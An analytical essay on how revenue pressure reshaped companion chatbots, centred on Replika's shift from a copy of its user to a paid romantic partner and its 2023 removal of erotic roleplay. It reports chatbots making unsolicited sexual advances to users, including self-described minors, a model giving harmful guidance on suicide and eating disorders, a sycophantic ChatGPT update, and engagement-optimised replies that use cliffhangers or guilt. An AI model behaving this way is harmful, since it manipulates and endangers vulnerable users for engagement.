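# How commercial pressure changes what companion chatbots are for

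## Companion chatbots, how they earn money, and how their purpose can change

A companion chatbot is a chatbot built or used for a continuing personal relationship rather than for a task. The user may treat it as a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a fictional character. The idea dates to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that rephrased people's sentences as questions, roughly as a psychotherapist might, and people confided in it. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) traces the commercial products from Microsoft's Xiaoice, launched in China in 2014, through Replika in 2017 to Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022 with characters that users write themselves.

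Several companion chatbots have ended up doing something other than what their makers first said they were for. A product's stated purpose is what its maker publicly said it was for at a given date. A change of purpose is a lasting departure from that statement in what the product does or in what its maker promotes or charges for.

### Companions and assistants

A task assistant's job ends when the task is done. If someone asks for a translation, for example, the assistant's maker can check whether it was good. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) describe companions as taskless chatbots that give empathetic replies, where assistants give neutral ones, and that are designed for long-term relationships. A companion's maker therefore has no obvious test of success and tends to measure how much people use it instead.

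State laws define companion chatbots in more detail. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines one as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as narrowly limited video-game characters and simple voice assistants. According to Rijo's summary, New York's definition covers systems that keep information between sessions to personalize their replies, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader because it does not depend on memory or unprompted messages.

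It is less clear whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, exclude general-purpose models because they see them as governed by different financial incentives. That is reasonable for a study of business models, but it leaves out most of the use of AI for companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product made for companionship.

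### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Most companion apps are freemium, meaning that basic chat is free and subscribers pay for extras such as voice calls. Companies also sell one-off items in the app (such as a new look or personality trait for the character), show advertising, license their technology and in some cases sell user data. Investors cover any costs that this revenue does not.

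Fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, according to research that Rijo cites from Deepsee.io, a firm that checks advertising quality. Consumers spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025, and the top 10% of the apps take 89% of the category's revenue.

The other 95% still cost money. A language model has to compute every reply on expensive chips, whereas another hour of play costs the maker of a downloaded game almost nothing. The free users who chat the most are therefore the most expensive to serve. PYMNTS pointed to this problem in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Rijo reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) that computing made up 45% of the company's costs, and that it was losing $8 million a month even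 though its advertising income had grown fivefold in 13 months.

Suppose an app has 100,000 monthly users and spends $0.50 a month on computing for each, or $600,000 a year in total. A subscription costs $70 a year, close to the $69.96 that De Freitas and colleagues recorded for Replika's annual plan. The app needs about 8,600 subscribers to cover computing alone. If the app store keeps 30%, the app receives $49 per subscriber and needs about 12,200.

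Before store fees, the share of users who must pay for the app to break even is 12c / p, where c is the monthly cost per user and p is the yearly price. Here it is 8.6%. This share does not depend on the number of users, so if an app loses money on 100,000 users, growth alone to a million makes the loss ten times as large.

Now suppose that 5% of users pay, which is about the highest share in the category. Income is $350,000 and the yearly loss is $250,000. The company adds a feature for subscribers only, and the paying share rises to 9%. Income rises to $630,000, leaving a surplus of $30,000. If the feature also gets people to chat more, and the monthly cost per user rises to $0.60, the company loses $90,000 a year and needs another feature. These figures would be the same whether or not the feature suited the chatbot's stated purpose.

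Advertising would also close the original gap if each free user brought in about 22 cents a month. Character.AI's $2.5 million a month, spread over the roughly twenty million monthly users it had in spring 2026, is about 12 cents each. Cheaper computing helps more. In a customer case study by the chipmaker AMD, a Character.AI executive credits new hardware with halving the company's cost per token (a token is a word or part of one). In the invented example, halving the cost would lower the break-even share to 4.3%, which an ordinary app could reach without a new feature. A company can also charge more per person. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* gives an investor-research estimate that Replika earns $24 million to $30 million a year from roughly 2 million users, or $12 to $15 per user. Character.AI had about ten times the audience, and Sacra likens it to a social entertainment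 network with a subscription attached.

### Where a company can change the behavior

A company that wants a different result can act in at least six places.

- Training. Engineers adjust the model on chosen text, or on scores for its replies. The user gets no notice, only a companion whose manner has shifted.
- Hidden instructions. Most chatbots run on a system prompt, a text that the operator writes and the user normally never sees, which sets the character's persona and rules. An employee can rewrite it in minutes.
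- Filters. Separate software blocks or replaces certain messages on their way in or out. The model underneath stays the same, so a companion can be warm in one message and give a canned refusal in the next.
- The paywall. The company decides which behavior is free and which costs money. It can make romance a paid extra, or cap free chat, without touching the model. The directory entry *Replika AI Companion* lists a free allowance of around 100 messages as of December 2026.
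- Advertising. Some firms now place advertisements inside conversations and not only around them, which gives advertisers a stake in what the character talks about.
- Replacement of the model. The company swaps the whole model for another, and everything about the character that depended on the old one may change at once.

Replacing the model is probably the bluntest of these. In August 2024, Character.AI announced that it would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). When it later retired older models and introduced one called PipSqueak 2, users posted about 1,000 comments in a feedback thread, almost all hostile, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. The thread is good evidence that the chatbots' behavior changed, but it provides little evidence of why the company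 switched models.

### Reward signals, proxies and Goodhart's law

A company that changes any of these needs a way to tell whether the change worked. The clearest public account comes from Chai Research, which runs a companion app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort to make Chai's chatbot more engaging. The paper is open about the commercial aim, which was retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days.

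Retention is slow to measure. The Chai team cared about retention at day 30, so each test took a month, and every user in it had to keep the same chatbot throughout. The team therefore looked for proxy measures, which are easy to count and stand in for what the maker wants. These included conversation length and how rarely users pressed the button for a different reply.

They turned each proxy into a reward signal, a score that makes some replies more likely and others less. First they automatically labeled a past reply as good if the user kept chatting, or if the user did not ask for another version. Next they trained a small second model, the reward model, to predict that label from the conversation so far. Then, without changing the chatbot itself, they had it draft four replies to each user message and showed the user only the one that the reward model scored highest.

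They measured the effect with an A/B test, giving different versions to separate groups of new users over the same thirty days. The figures are gains relative to a version with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

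The margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points either way, so the exact sizes are loose. Still, the version that did most for conversation length did least for retention. A team that looked only at length, which it can read off within a day, would have shipped the worst of the three by its own standard. (Oddly, requests for another reply fell by about 8% in all three groups, so the second version's advantage did not come from doing its own job better.)

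This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure that tracked a goal well enough tends to stop tracking it once people optimize for the measure. A reply's score is G + E, where G is the part that reflects what the maker wants and E is everything else that affects the score. Among a few ordinary replies, the one with the highest score is usually good. When the maker searches harder for high scores, more of the top replies score well because of E, especially if E can vary more than G. If the score is conversation length, E might come from ending every message on a cliffhanger or making the user feel guilty about leaving.

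Chai's engineers can adjust how strongly their system favors longer conversations by changing the number of replies it drafts. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it would have quadrupled the cost of generating replies, so the team stayed with four.

Retention is only a proxy if the stated purpose is to relieve loneliness. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, which may be enough for an entertainment app. Muldoon and Parke argue that companion chatbots have an inherent "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to treat. They concede that a service people value can benefit both developer and user up to a point. Their argument is based on incentives and needs measurements to support it.

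Kirk and colleagues altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with users, and assigned 2,028 adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful but reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the month of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. A company that trains on first impressions will therefore overrate warmth. But the most appealing versions were only moderately warm, so training for engagement would not push a chatbot all the way to the relationship-seeking extreme.

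The evidence on harm is more limited. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), heavier use predicted lower well-being later, but only indirectly, through continued use, and the coefficients were very small (0.02 to 0.03). De Freitas and colleagues point to an experiment in which companions reduced loneliness. So what keeps people using a companion can clearly differ from what is good for them, but nobody has shown that it usually does. The best-known failure of a reward signal involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, which became so flattering after an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew the update.

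### Telling commercial causes from others

A company that needed money and then changed its product did not necessarily change it for the money. The best evidence that it did would be an internal record showing that staff compared two versions on revenue or retention and released the one that did better. Chai published something close to this, which is rare. Timing is weaker evidence. A price rise in the same week as a new feature suggests a link, but companies release changes together for many reasons. Staff accounts can reveal motive, though former employees and people in litigation have their own reasons to slant what they say.

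In September 2025 the FTC, the US federal consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI. Luka, which makes Replika, was not among them. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires each company to give the date of every change in price and main features, its monthly revenue by source, any link it has drawn between engagement and income, its plans for longer or more frequent chats, and concerns that employees raised. Each company must also explain how it decided what sexual content to allow. Outsiders may not learn much from the answers, because the agency reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

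Regulators, lawsuits and app stores can also cause changes, and the changes they cause look somewhat different. A change that a regulator forced should come soon after the order, as when Replika removed erotic roleplay (sexual conversation in which the chatbot plays a partner) after an Italian order in February 2023. If the company was reluctant, the change should also be limited to that country. Lawsuits work more slowly and tend to produce changes that address what the plaintiffs alleged. App stores can press a company through age ratings and the threat of removal, but they apply this pressure unevenly. Of 306 companion apps that Deepsee.io found in both main stores, 106 were open to minors on Google's but rated 17+ on Apple's.

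Technical limits should affect paying and free users alike and ease as hardware improves, but they can look like commercial choices. For example, Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a company might choose a smaller, duller model simply because it answers faster.

User demand is the hardest possible cause to separate from money, because demand reaches the company mostly as revenue. The order of events helps a little. Demand is a plausible cause if users were already steering conversations toward romance before the company advertised it or charged for it, but much less plausible if the advertisements came first.

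## Replika from 2015 to 2022: a memorial chatbot becomes a paid romantic partner

Luka, the San Francisco startup that makes Replika, says that users brought romance to the app, while its critics say that Luka promoted romance to sell subscriptions. The order of events helps show which parts of each account are right.

### From a restaurant bot to a copy of the user

Years before she made Replika, Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, saw how attached people could get to a chatbot. In a September 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she described a project from around 2012 that would have let Russians bank by text message. Her team thought customers might stay longer if the bank's chatbot talked to them like a friend. She built a crude trial version from if-then rules and went to poor factory towns to interview its users. One woman cried and said no one really cared for her that much. Kuyda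 decided that people were "unfortunately" ready for this kind of chatbot, although the technology was not.

Luka developed conversation software before it had a product to use it in. Its restaurant-recommendation bot started as a demonstration, and the team went on to try 40 or 50 other chatbots, which attracted almost no users. Kuyda and her colleagues then spent a few weeks rating their own daily conversations from 1 (they would pay to avoid it) to 10 (they would pay to have it). They gave a 1 to customer support calls and anything to do with scheduling. They rated talks with therapists and old friends near the top, and in those the person paying would do most of the talking. A chatbot that listened also looked easier to build than a witty one. Luka was therefore looking for conversations people would pay for before Replika existed, although it had in mind something closer to therapy than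 to romance.

In November 2015 a speeding driver in Moscow killed Kuyda's close friend Roman Mazurenko. She fed his text messages into Luka's software to make a chatbot that wrote like him. Luka opened it to the public in 2016. IBTimes UK's *Communicating from beyond the grave* explained that anyone with the Luka app, which also had bots for restaurants and weather, could type @Roman and talk to it. Kuyda already thought the future of bots lay in friendship, according to Cool Hunting's *Symposium Stockholm 2016*.

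Kuyda told Quartz (2017) that people who had tried the Mazurenko bot wrote in to ask for their own bots. Some wanted a copy of themselves, and others wanted a copy of someone they had lost. Luka responded by releasing Replika on Apple's app store on March 13, 2017. A user spent hours answering questions, and a neural network learned from the answers to write messages as that user would. "You talk to it, and it becomes you," Kuyda told Bloomberg, in an interview that The American Genius quoted. Other people could then chat with the copy. Luka hoped that the copy would one day handle tasks for its owner, such as scheduling.

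That stated purpose did not last long. From the start, the app also had a private daily session in which Replika asked about the user's day and their mood on a scale out of 10. The Quartz reporter, who began in a bad week with ratings of about 4, found the sessions more helpful than the copy of himself, which he worried was more depressed than he was. Some users told Luka that they had few other people to talk to. By October, Luka had also released the app for Android, and *Being friends with yourself* (Nima, 2017) described Replika as both a friend and an artificial replica of its user. Replika was still not running errands. In November, ISPR's *What my personal chat bot is teaching me about AI’s future* (2017) noted that it could not reply to emails. In Bustle's *The Replika App Is Driving A Wellness Revolution With Artificial Intelligence*, Kuyda described the aim as an AI friend that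 would help people process their feelings.

There is little evidence that money drove this first change, from a copy of a person to a friend. Users responded to the friend, and Luka was not yet charging much for it. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* describes the 2017 product as looking much like a therapy app, with a cute egg as its avatar. Users could pay extra for certain chats. Kuyda says clinical psychologists from UC Berkeley designed them.

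### From friend to partner

New York Magazine reports that people started using Replika for sex almost immediately and that the company "rolled out new features accordingly". Kuyda had noticed this by 2018 and disliked it, according to a history of the app on the blog Roll to Disbelieve. She later said that some users had tried to roleplay romantic situations and that "our initial reaction was to shut it down" (quoted in *Replika*, a critic's long post about the company; giovanh, 2023).

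The Roll to Disbelieve author installed Replika in 2017 or 2018, expecting to train a copy of herself, and named it Robin. The app later asked whether she wanted her relationship with Robin to be friendly, romantic or something else. This confused her, since Robin was supposed to be a copy of her. She chose "friend", but around 2019 Robin sent messages in the stage-direction style of online roleplay, describing itself pouncing on her and kissing her. She told it to stop and it apologized, but a little later it tried to cuddle.

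By 2020, Replika offered relationship options, voice calls and an augmented-reality mode that projected the character into the user's room. New York Magazine reports that the augmented-reality mode was inspired by Joi, the hologram girlfriend in *Blade Runner 2049*, and quotes Kuyda saying that the company "wanted to build Her", after the film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant. These film references are weak evidence of a business plan, but they show that the company had at least considered that users might want an AI girlfriend.

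Around the same year, Luka moved romance and erotic roleplay behind the paywall, so free users could officially have Replika only as a friend. Roll to Disbelieve gives the date from memory as "around 2020", and former OpenAI staff also remember Replika starting to charge for erotic messages at about that time.

In the September 2020 interview, Kuyda still described the product's purpose as reducing loneliness, which she called the company's "north star metric," and said that Luka optimized both the product and its business models for it. Luka followed users over time with standard loneliness questionnaires and also asked them after a conversation whether they felt better, worse or the same. She said that 80% of conversations made people feel better. That quick rating is only a proxy for reduced loneliness, because an enjoyable romantic chat would score well whether or not the user was less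 lonely six months later.

### What users paid, and how many of them did

A subscription cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. According to De Freitas and colleagues, it unlocked a choice of relationship status (friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor), voice calls, and virtual and augmented reality. The app's description of the spouse option invited users to exchange vows and roleplay married life. Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) reports that sexting and erotic roleplay were officially available only in the paid tier. Users paid separately to change the character's looks, personality and knowledge, or to buy a $20 engagement ring.

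The lifetime plan cost a little over four times as much as the annual one. Each sale brought in cash at once, but the company then had to pay for the computing behind the buyer's chats for as long as they continued.

Roughly half of all Replika users were in romantic relationships with their chatbot, according to De Freitas and colleagues, who take the figure from a 2022 Harvard case study. New York Magazine reports that most paying subscribers chose a romantic status, and giovanh cites Kuyda saying much the same.

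The figure of half for all users is hard to reconcile with the paywall, because only subscribers could select "partner" or "spouse", and they made up just a quarter of users even by the company's highest count. Perhaps many free users considered the relationship romantic without the official setting. Some may have started before the paywall was introduced. The figure may also have originally described subscribers only and later been repeated without that qualifier.

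The number of subscribers is also unclear. Three reports that give a subscriber figure all put Replika at about 2 million users, though two say "active" and the third says "total". New York Magazine reports that 5% of them pay, or about 100,000 people. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), a Reuters report from March 2023, gives the company's figure as 250,000. Four months later, the company's figure was 500,000, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). New York Magazine also reports that the paywalled features brought in $35 million in 2022, which allows a rough check of these subscriber figures.

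| Paying users | Share of 2 million | Average payment if the total was $35 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | $350 |
| 250,000 | 12.5% | $140 |
| 500,000 | 25% | $70 |

An average of $350 is more than the lifetime plan cost, so 100,000 subscribers looks too low, unless they also bought many outfits or many other people paid for part of the year and left. An average of $70 would mean that almost everyone took the annual plan and bought nothing else. The middle figure best fits a mixture of plans. These estimates are rough because the subscriber counts date from 2023 and the revenue from 2022, but they suggest that Replika persuaded an unusually large share of its users to pay, compared with fewer than 5% in the companion category as a whole.

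Quartz reported 100,000 Replika downloads in 2017, and by January 2023 Vice reported 10 million on Android alone. Only about 2 million users were active, so most people who downloaded the app did not keep using it. The download figures do not show how much of the growth was due to the pandemic, but use rose sharply enough during it that Replika's model supplier noticed.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

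Replika's conversation was at first mostly hand-scripted, and AI took over more of it as the technology improved. In 2020, some of that AI came from OpenAI, which had not yet released ChatGPT but let outside developers, including Luka, pay to use its language model in their own products. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs what followed. It was part of a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

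Use of Replika boomed during the pandemic, which led OpenAI's safety and policy researchers to look more closely at the app. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, says many users had fallen in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Signs of dependence appeared when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalls distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

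Some users were thus treating something Luka had just started charging for as mental health care, which OpenAI had not trained its model to provide. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of its answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance.

OpenAI's staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology at all, while their opponents said adults should be free to do what they wanted. Both sides had a point, but they were partly arguing about different kinds of users. The case for adult freedom is stronger for someone who wants erotic fiction than for someone who feels unable to cope without the companion and has just hit a paywall. In 2025, Krueger said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", though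 she was speaking about chatbots trained to keep people coming back, not just Replika.

Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together. In 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers from using its tools for "adult content", a ban it later planned to relax for ChatGPT's adult users. Replika continued to sell romance after the split. By January 2023, according to Vice, Replika said on its website that the app ran on the company's own GPT-3 model together with scripted dialogue. A supplier can refuse to support a use it thinks harmful, but it loses its leverage once the customer finds or builds another model.

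### Advances that users had not asked for

Vice reports that in 2021 some users complained that their Replikas had suddenly become sexually aggressive. The complaints continued for nearly two years and came from users who had said no, users of the free version, and people who said they were minors. When a Vice reporter tried the app, her free Replika, officially a friend, asked several times for romantic roleplay. After she paid and chose the girlfriend setting, it sent suggestive pictures unprompted.

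Roll to Disbelieve attributes the free Replika's flirting to shared learning, though it could also be read as a way to sell the paid version, which went further. On this account, all Replikas learned from everyone's conversations, so the habits of romantic users spread to the rest. Users could mark each reply as loving, funny, meaningless or offensive, or give it a thumbs up or down. If a fifth of users wanted romance and each of them rated five times as many replies as any other user, they would supply 56% of the ratings. If Luka used those ratings as a reward signal for a shared model, it would have trained the model mainly on that fifth's preferences.

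Nobody outside Luka has shown that it trained Replika this way. If the blogger is right that the flirting began around 2019, it began before the paywall, which is evidence against it having started as a sales technique. That timing does not explain why free users were still receiving advances in January 2023. Luka could have tested for this as easily as the reporter did. The complaints cannot show whether Luka left the problem alone because it was hard to fix or because it helped sales.

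### The advertising and its dates

Luka initially marketed Replika as "the AI companion who cares", and its early advertising was not sexual. At some point it began to use female avatars in its advertisements because, Kuyda told New York Magazine, they attracted more subscribers than male ones. Luka also let female Replikas send selfies in lingerie months before it let male ones do so, although about half of the users were women.

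The openly sexual campaign came later. In January 2023, Vice reported that it had begun on Instagram and TikTok "within the last year", which puts its start in 2022. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic roleplay phenomenon* describes advertisements from late 2022 that used popular meme formats and promised "NSFW pics" (not safe for work, meaning sexual) and "hot roleplay".

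Luka has described this campaign as smaller than others thought. A representative told PC Gamer that a single advertisement about romance had run for less than two weeks. Kuyda told Reuters that the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures during a short experiment with "hot selfies", which she did not consider sexual because the characters were not fully naked. She also appears to have written on Reddit on February 3, 2023, that the campaigns had stopped and that "the test was unfortunate", as Vice reported.

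The campaign ran for more than two weeks, although one advertisement may well have run for less. PC Gamer describes several advertisements, and reporters saw them over a period of months. Roll to Disbelieve quotes a user's comment from a thread about a Replika advertisement on Twitter that is dated March 8, more than a month after the campaigns had supposedly ended.

### Who brought romance to Replika

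According to Kuyda, Luka built a friend, and she told New York Magazine that some users were "misappropriating the product". She told Reuters that the company had never promised adult content, and she told Vice that the app's original idea, companionship and a mirror for one's thoughts, "never changed".

The dates support her account of how the sexual use began. Users were steering Replika toward sex soon after the 2017 launch, about three years before Luka charged for sexual content and about five before it ran sexual advertisements. The product Luka was selling then looked like therapy. giovanh's claim that the company was acting in bad faith "from the start" does not fit this history, and the advertisements came far too late to have created the demand.

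The rest of her account is less convincing. The original idea did change, since Replika began as a copy of its user. Users could not have added a "spouse" setting, a $20 ring or a lingerie selfie to the app, and they did not write the advertisements. giovanh is right that these were design decisions. The claim that Luka never promised adult content might have been true in 2019, but not once the company was advertising "hot roleplay".

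Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years, gives a more moderate version of the critics' case. He told Reuters that the company embraced sexual content once it realized this could boost subscriptions. His account fits well with the order of events, in which users came first, then the paywall, then the advertising. However, Rodichev runs a rival chatbot company, Ex-human, and Kuyda disputes that Replika lured users with promises of sex.

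Matching dates do not prove his account of the motive. A paywall makes money from romance, but it also limits romance to people with a means of payment, which a company uneasy about minors could have wanted. The subscription also included other features, such as voice calls, so the fact that most subscribers chose a romantic partner does not show that they paid for the romance, though one told Vice that he subscribed purely for roleplay and sexting. Internal evidence is missing on what Luka expected to earn when it set the paywall in 2020, and on whether it ever compared subscriptions with and without the erotic content. The advertising is easier to judge, because a company that wanted less sexual use of its product would have had no reason to pay for those advertisements.

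## Replika in 2023: erotic roleplay is removed and partly restored

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against Luka. Kuyda apparently wrote the same day that Replika's sexual advertising had stopped. At about the same time, Replikas worldwide began refusing erotic roleplay. Luka had not warned its customers. Seven weeks later it restored the feature, but only for people who had opened their accounts before February 1.

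### What Italy ordered

The authority, known as Garante privacy or the Garante, acted after press reports of tests in which Replika gave children highly unsuitable replies. Its order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), is dated the previous day and lists the findings of the authority's own checks. To open an account, a user gave a name, an email address and a gender, and Luka did not try to establish the user's age. The app did not block people even when they wrote that they were minors. Luka's age rules were also inconsistent. Both main app stores rated Replika for ages 17 and up, while its terms of service banned only children under 13 and let older minors use it with a parent's permission.

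The rest of the order concerns privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for using personal data. Luka's privacy policy did not clearly state the company's basis and disclosed nothing about its use of children's data. The Garante reasoned that a contract could not be the basis for using children's data because minors in Italy cannot enter into such contracts.

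On its website and in the app stores, Luka presented Replika as a chatbot that improves mood and helps users learn coping skills, calm anxiety and work toward goals such as stress management and "the search for love". The Garante believed that an app meant to affect people's moods could put fragile users at greater risk.

The order required Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and invited it to report within 20 days on what it had done. De Freitas and colleagues put the possible fine at up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. The Garante did not tell Luka to remove sexual content from Replika, in Italy or anywhere else.

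### Why Luka removed the feature everywhere

Luka complied by making Replika unavailable in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the authority's final decision, summarizes the company's first letter, dated March 3, 2023, in which Luka reported that it had blocked both the app and the website there. Removing erotic roleplay in other countries was a separate decision.

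Replika removed erotic roleplay abruptly. According to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, new filters shut down any conversation involving sexual content, even for users with a long romantic history with their character. The stock reply was "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or whether it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

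PC Gamer reported complaints that ordinary conversation had also become worse. Some free users, who were never supposed to have erotic roleplay, wrote that their Replikas' personalities had changed. A filter that blocked only sexual messages should not have these effects, so Luka may also have altered the model, or the filter may have blocked many harmless affectionate messages.

A few weeks later, Kuyda told Motherboard that the app was never meant to be erotic, although Luka's own advertisements suggested otherwise. She said that generative models had come to produce 80% to 90% of the conversation and that the Replikas had taken users' romantic conversations further. The store description that the Garante cited gives her limited support, since it mentions love but not sex.

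The Italian case gives some support to the Roll to Disbelieve blogger's point about generative models. According to Garante privacy, Luka explained in May 2023 that it refined Replika's language model on snippets of conversation together with users' reactions to them. So by then reactions fed a shared model, as she had supposed, although it is still unclear how much they changed it.

The Italian order may not have caused the removal, although the timing suggests it did and De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as Luka's response to it. The order did not require the removal and had no force outside Italy. The cut-off date Luka later chose for restoring the feature, February 1, is also a day before the order. This may mean the change was already under way, or only that Luka picked the first of the month.

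Fear of what might come next is probably a better explanation. Luka had no age checks, so it could not tell which users were children, and the only quick way to keep sexual messages from children was to stop sending them to anyone. Authorities in other EU countries enforce the same regulation and could have read the same press reports. Those reports could also have led Luka to act without Italy's intervention.

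A commercial motive for the removal is harder to find. The company took away a feature that some subscribers were paying for, and hundreds of forum posts about refunds followed. It may have hoped to earn more in the long run from a product more acceptable to app stores and investors, but no evidence of this has come out.

### The return, for existing customers

Late on Friday, March 24, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that many users had found the abrupt change "incredibly hurtful" and that the only remedy was to return their partners exactly as they had been. Reuters covered the announcement that weekend in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (Wikipedia's date of May 2023 for the announcement is wrong). Travis Butterworth, a customer in Denver who had designated his Replika,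 Lily Rose, as his wife, switched back at three in the morning. He was delighted, but he worried that Luka's developers would now forget Lily Rose as an obsolete model.

Kuyda told Reuters that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back by Saturday. At 1% to 4%, that would be 20,000 to 80,000 people if all of Replika's roughly 2 million users were eligible, or 2,500 to 10,000 if only the 250,000 subscribers the company reported that month were. She was speaking less than a day after the announcement, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people wanted the feature.

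The partial restoration looks much more commercial than the removal. De Freitas and colleagues note that Luka gained most of its customers by word of mouth, and its most active customers were now publicly telling each other to request refunds, or at least discussing it. The February 1 cutoff makes sense as a way to calm people who had already paid and grown attached, but little sense as a way to protect children, because a teenager who had joined in January was also eligible.

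Luka kept erotic roleplay closed to new customers, though, which it would not have done if it had cared only about revenue. The Italian case probably explains why. On March 31, Luka asked the Garante to lift the order and listed its safety measures, which included limiting sexual conversations to users active on February 1. A week earlier, it had announced the same arrangement to customers as a restoration, which was also accurate.

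Kuyda also promised a separate app for romance, developed with relationship experts and psychologists. By July 2023 Luka had launched it as Blush, which Kahn describes as a spin-off brand for users who want a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. In theory, Luka could now return Replika to its stated purpose of friendship and still keep the customers who wanted romance or sex.

### How attached Replika's users were

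De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies on how people relate to companion chatbots and what happens when a company changes one. The first two measured attachment.

Study 1 used a survey posted in four Replika forums on Reddit, which got 101 usable responses. Participants answered the same three questions about their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand, an app and their own Replika. They rated how far they could count on each when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with the relationship, both out of 100. For closeness, they picked one of seven drawings of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

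On all three measures, Replika ranked above everything except a close family member. The paper's abstract describes this as feeling closer to Replika than to a "best human friend", but the survey asked about a close friend.

The participants were hardly typical, even of Replika's users. One of the four forums was called "replika_uncensored", and 72% of the participants had monthly subscriptions. The researchers suggested that they were unusually reclusive, because they felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. People in romantic relationships with their Replika and people with lifetime subscriptions reported feeling closest to it. The study is good evidence that some users have very strong attachments, but it cannot be used to estimate how many do.

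In Study 2, the researchers recruited 120 users through Replika's official Reddit and Discord channels, with the help of its chief executive, and asked them to imagine that something they valued had ceased to exist. The list consisted of their Replika, a pet, and a favorite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Participants first rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, then whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. The researchers separated disappointment and frustration from mourning so that people who were merely annoyed could say so.

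Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for a Replika and 47 for a brand. Only a pet scored higher than the Replika, at 75. Users thought they would grieve for their Replika in a way they would not grieve for an app. They did not simply rate the Replika higher on everything, since disappointment was 75 for both the Replika and a favorite app.

Weekly hours of use explained about 17% of the variation in mourning, while the type of thing people were losing explained 6%. Part of the gap between a Replika and a brand may therefore reflect how much time people spend talking to their Replika. People were also predicting how much they would mourn, and such predictions are not always accurate.

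### What users wrote after the removal

To study a real loss in Study 3, De Freitas and colleagues downloaded every Reddit post from January and February 2023 in forums with "replika" in their names. They divided the 12,793 posts, written by 3,784 users, at February 3. One language model classified each post as positive, negative or neutral, and another assigned it an emotion. The researchers also searched for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", and for the word "refund".

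| Replika forums on Reddit | Before February 3 | After February 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts that were negative rose from about a quarter to well over a third, and the increase lasted for most of the month. This is a fairer measure of the change in mood than the sixfold rise in the number of negative posts, because people were posting four times as much overall.

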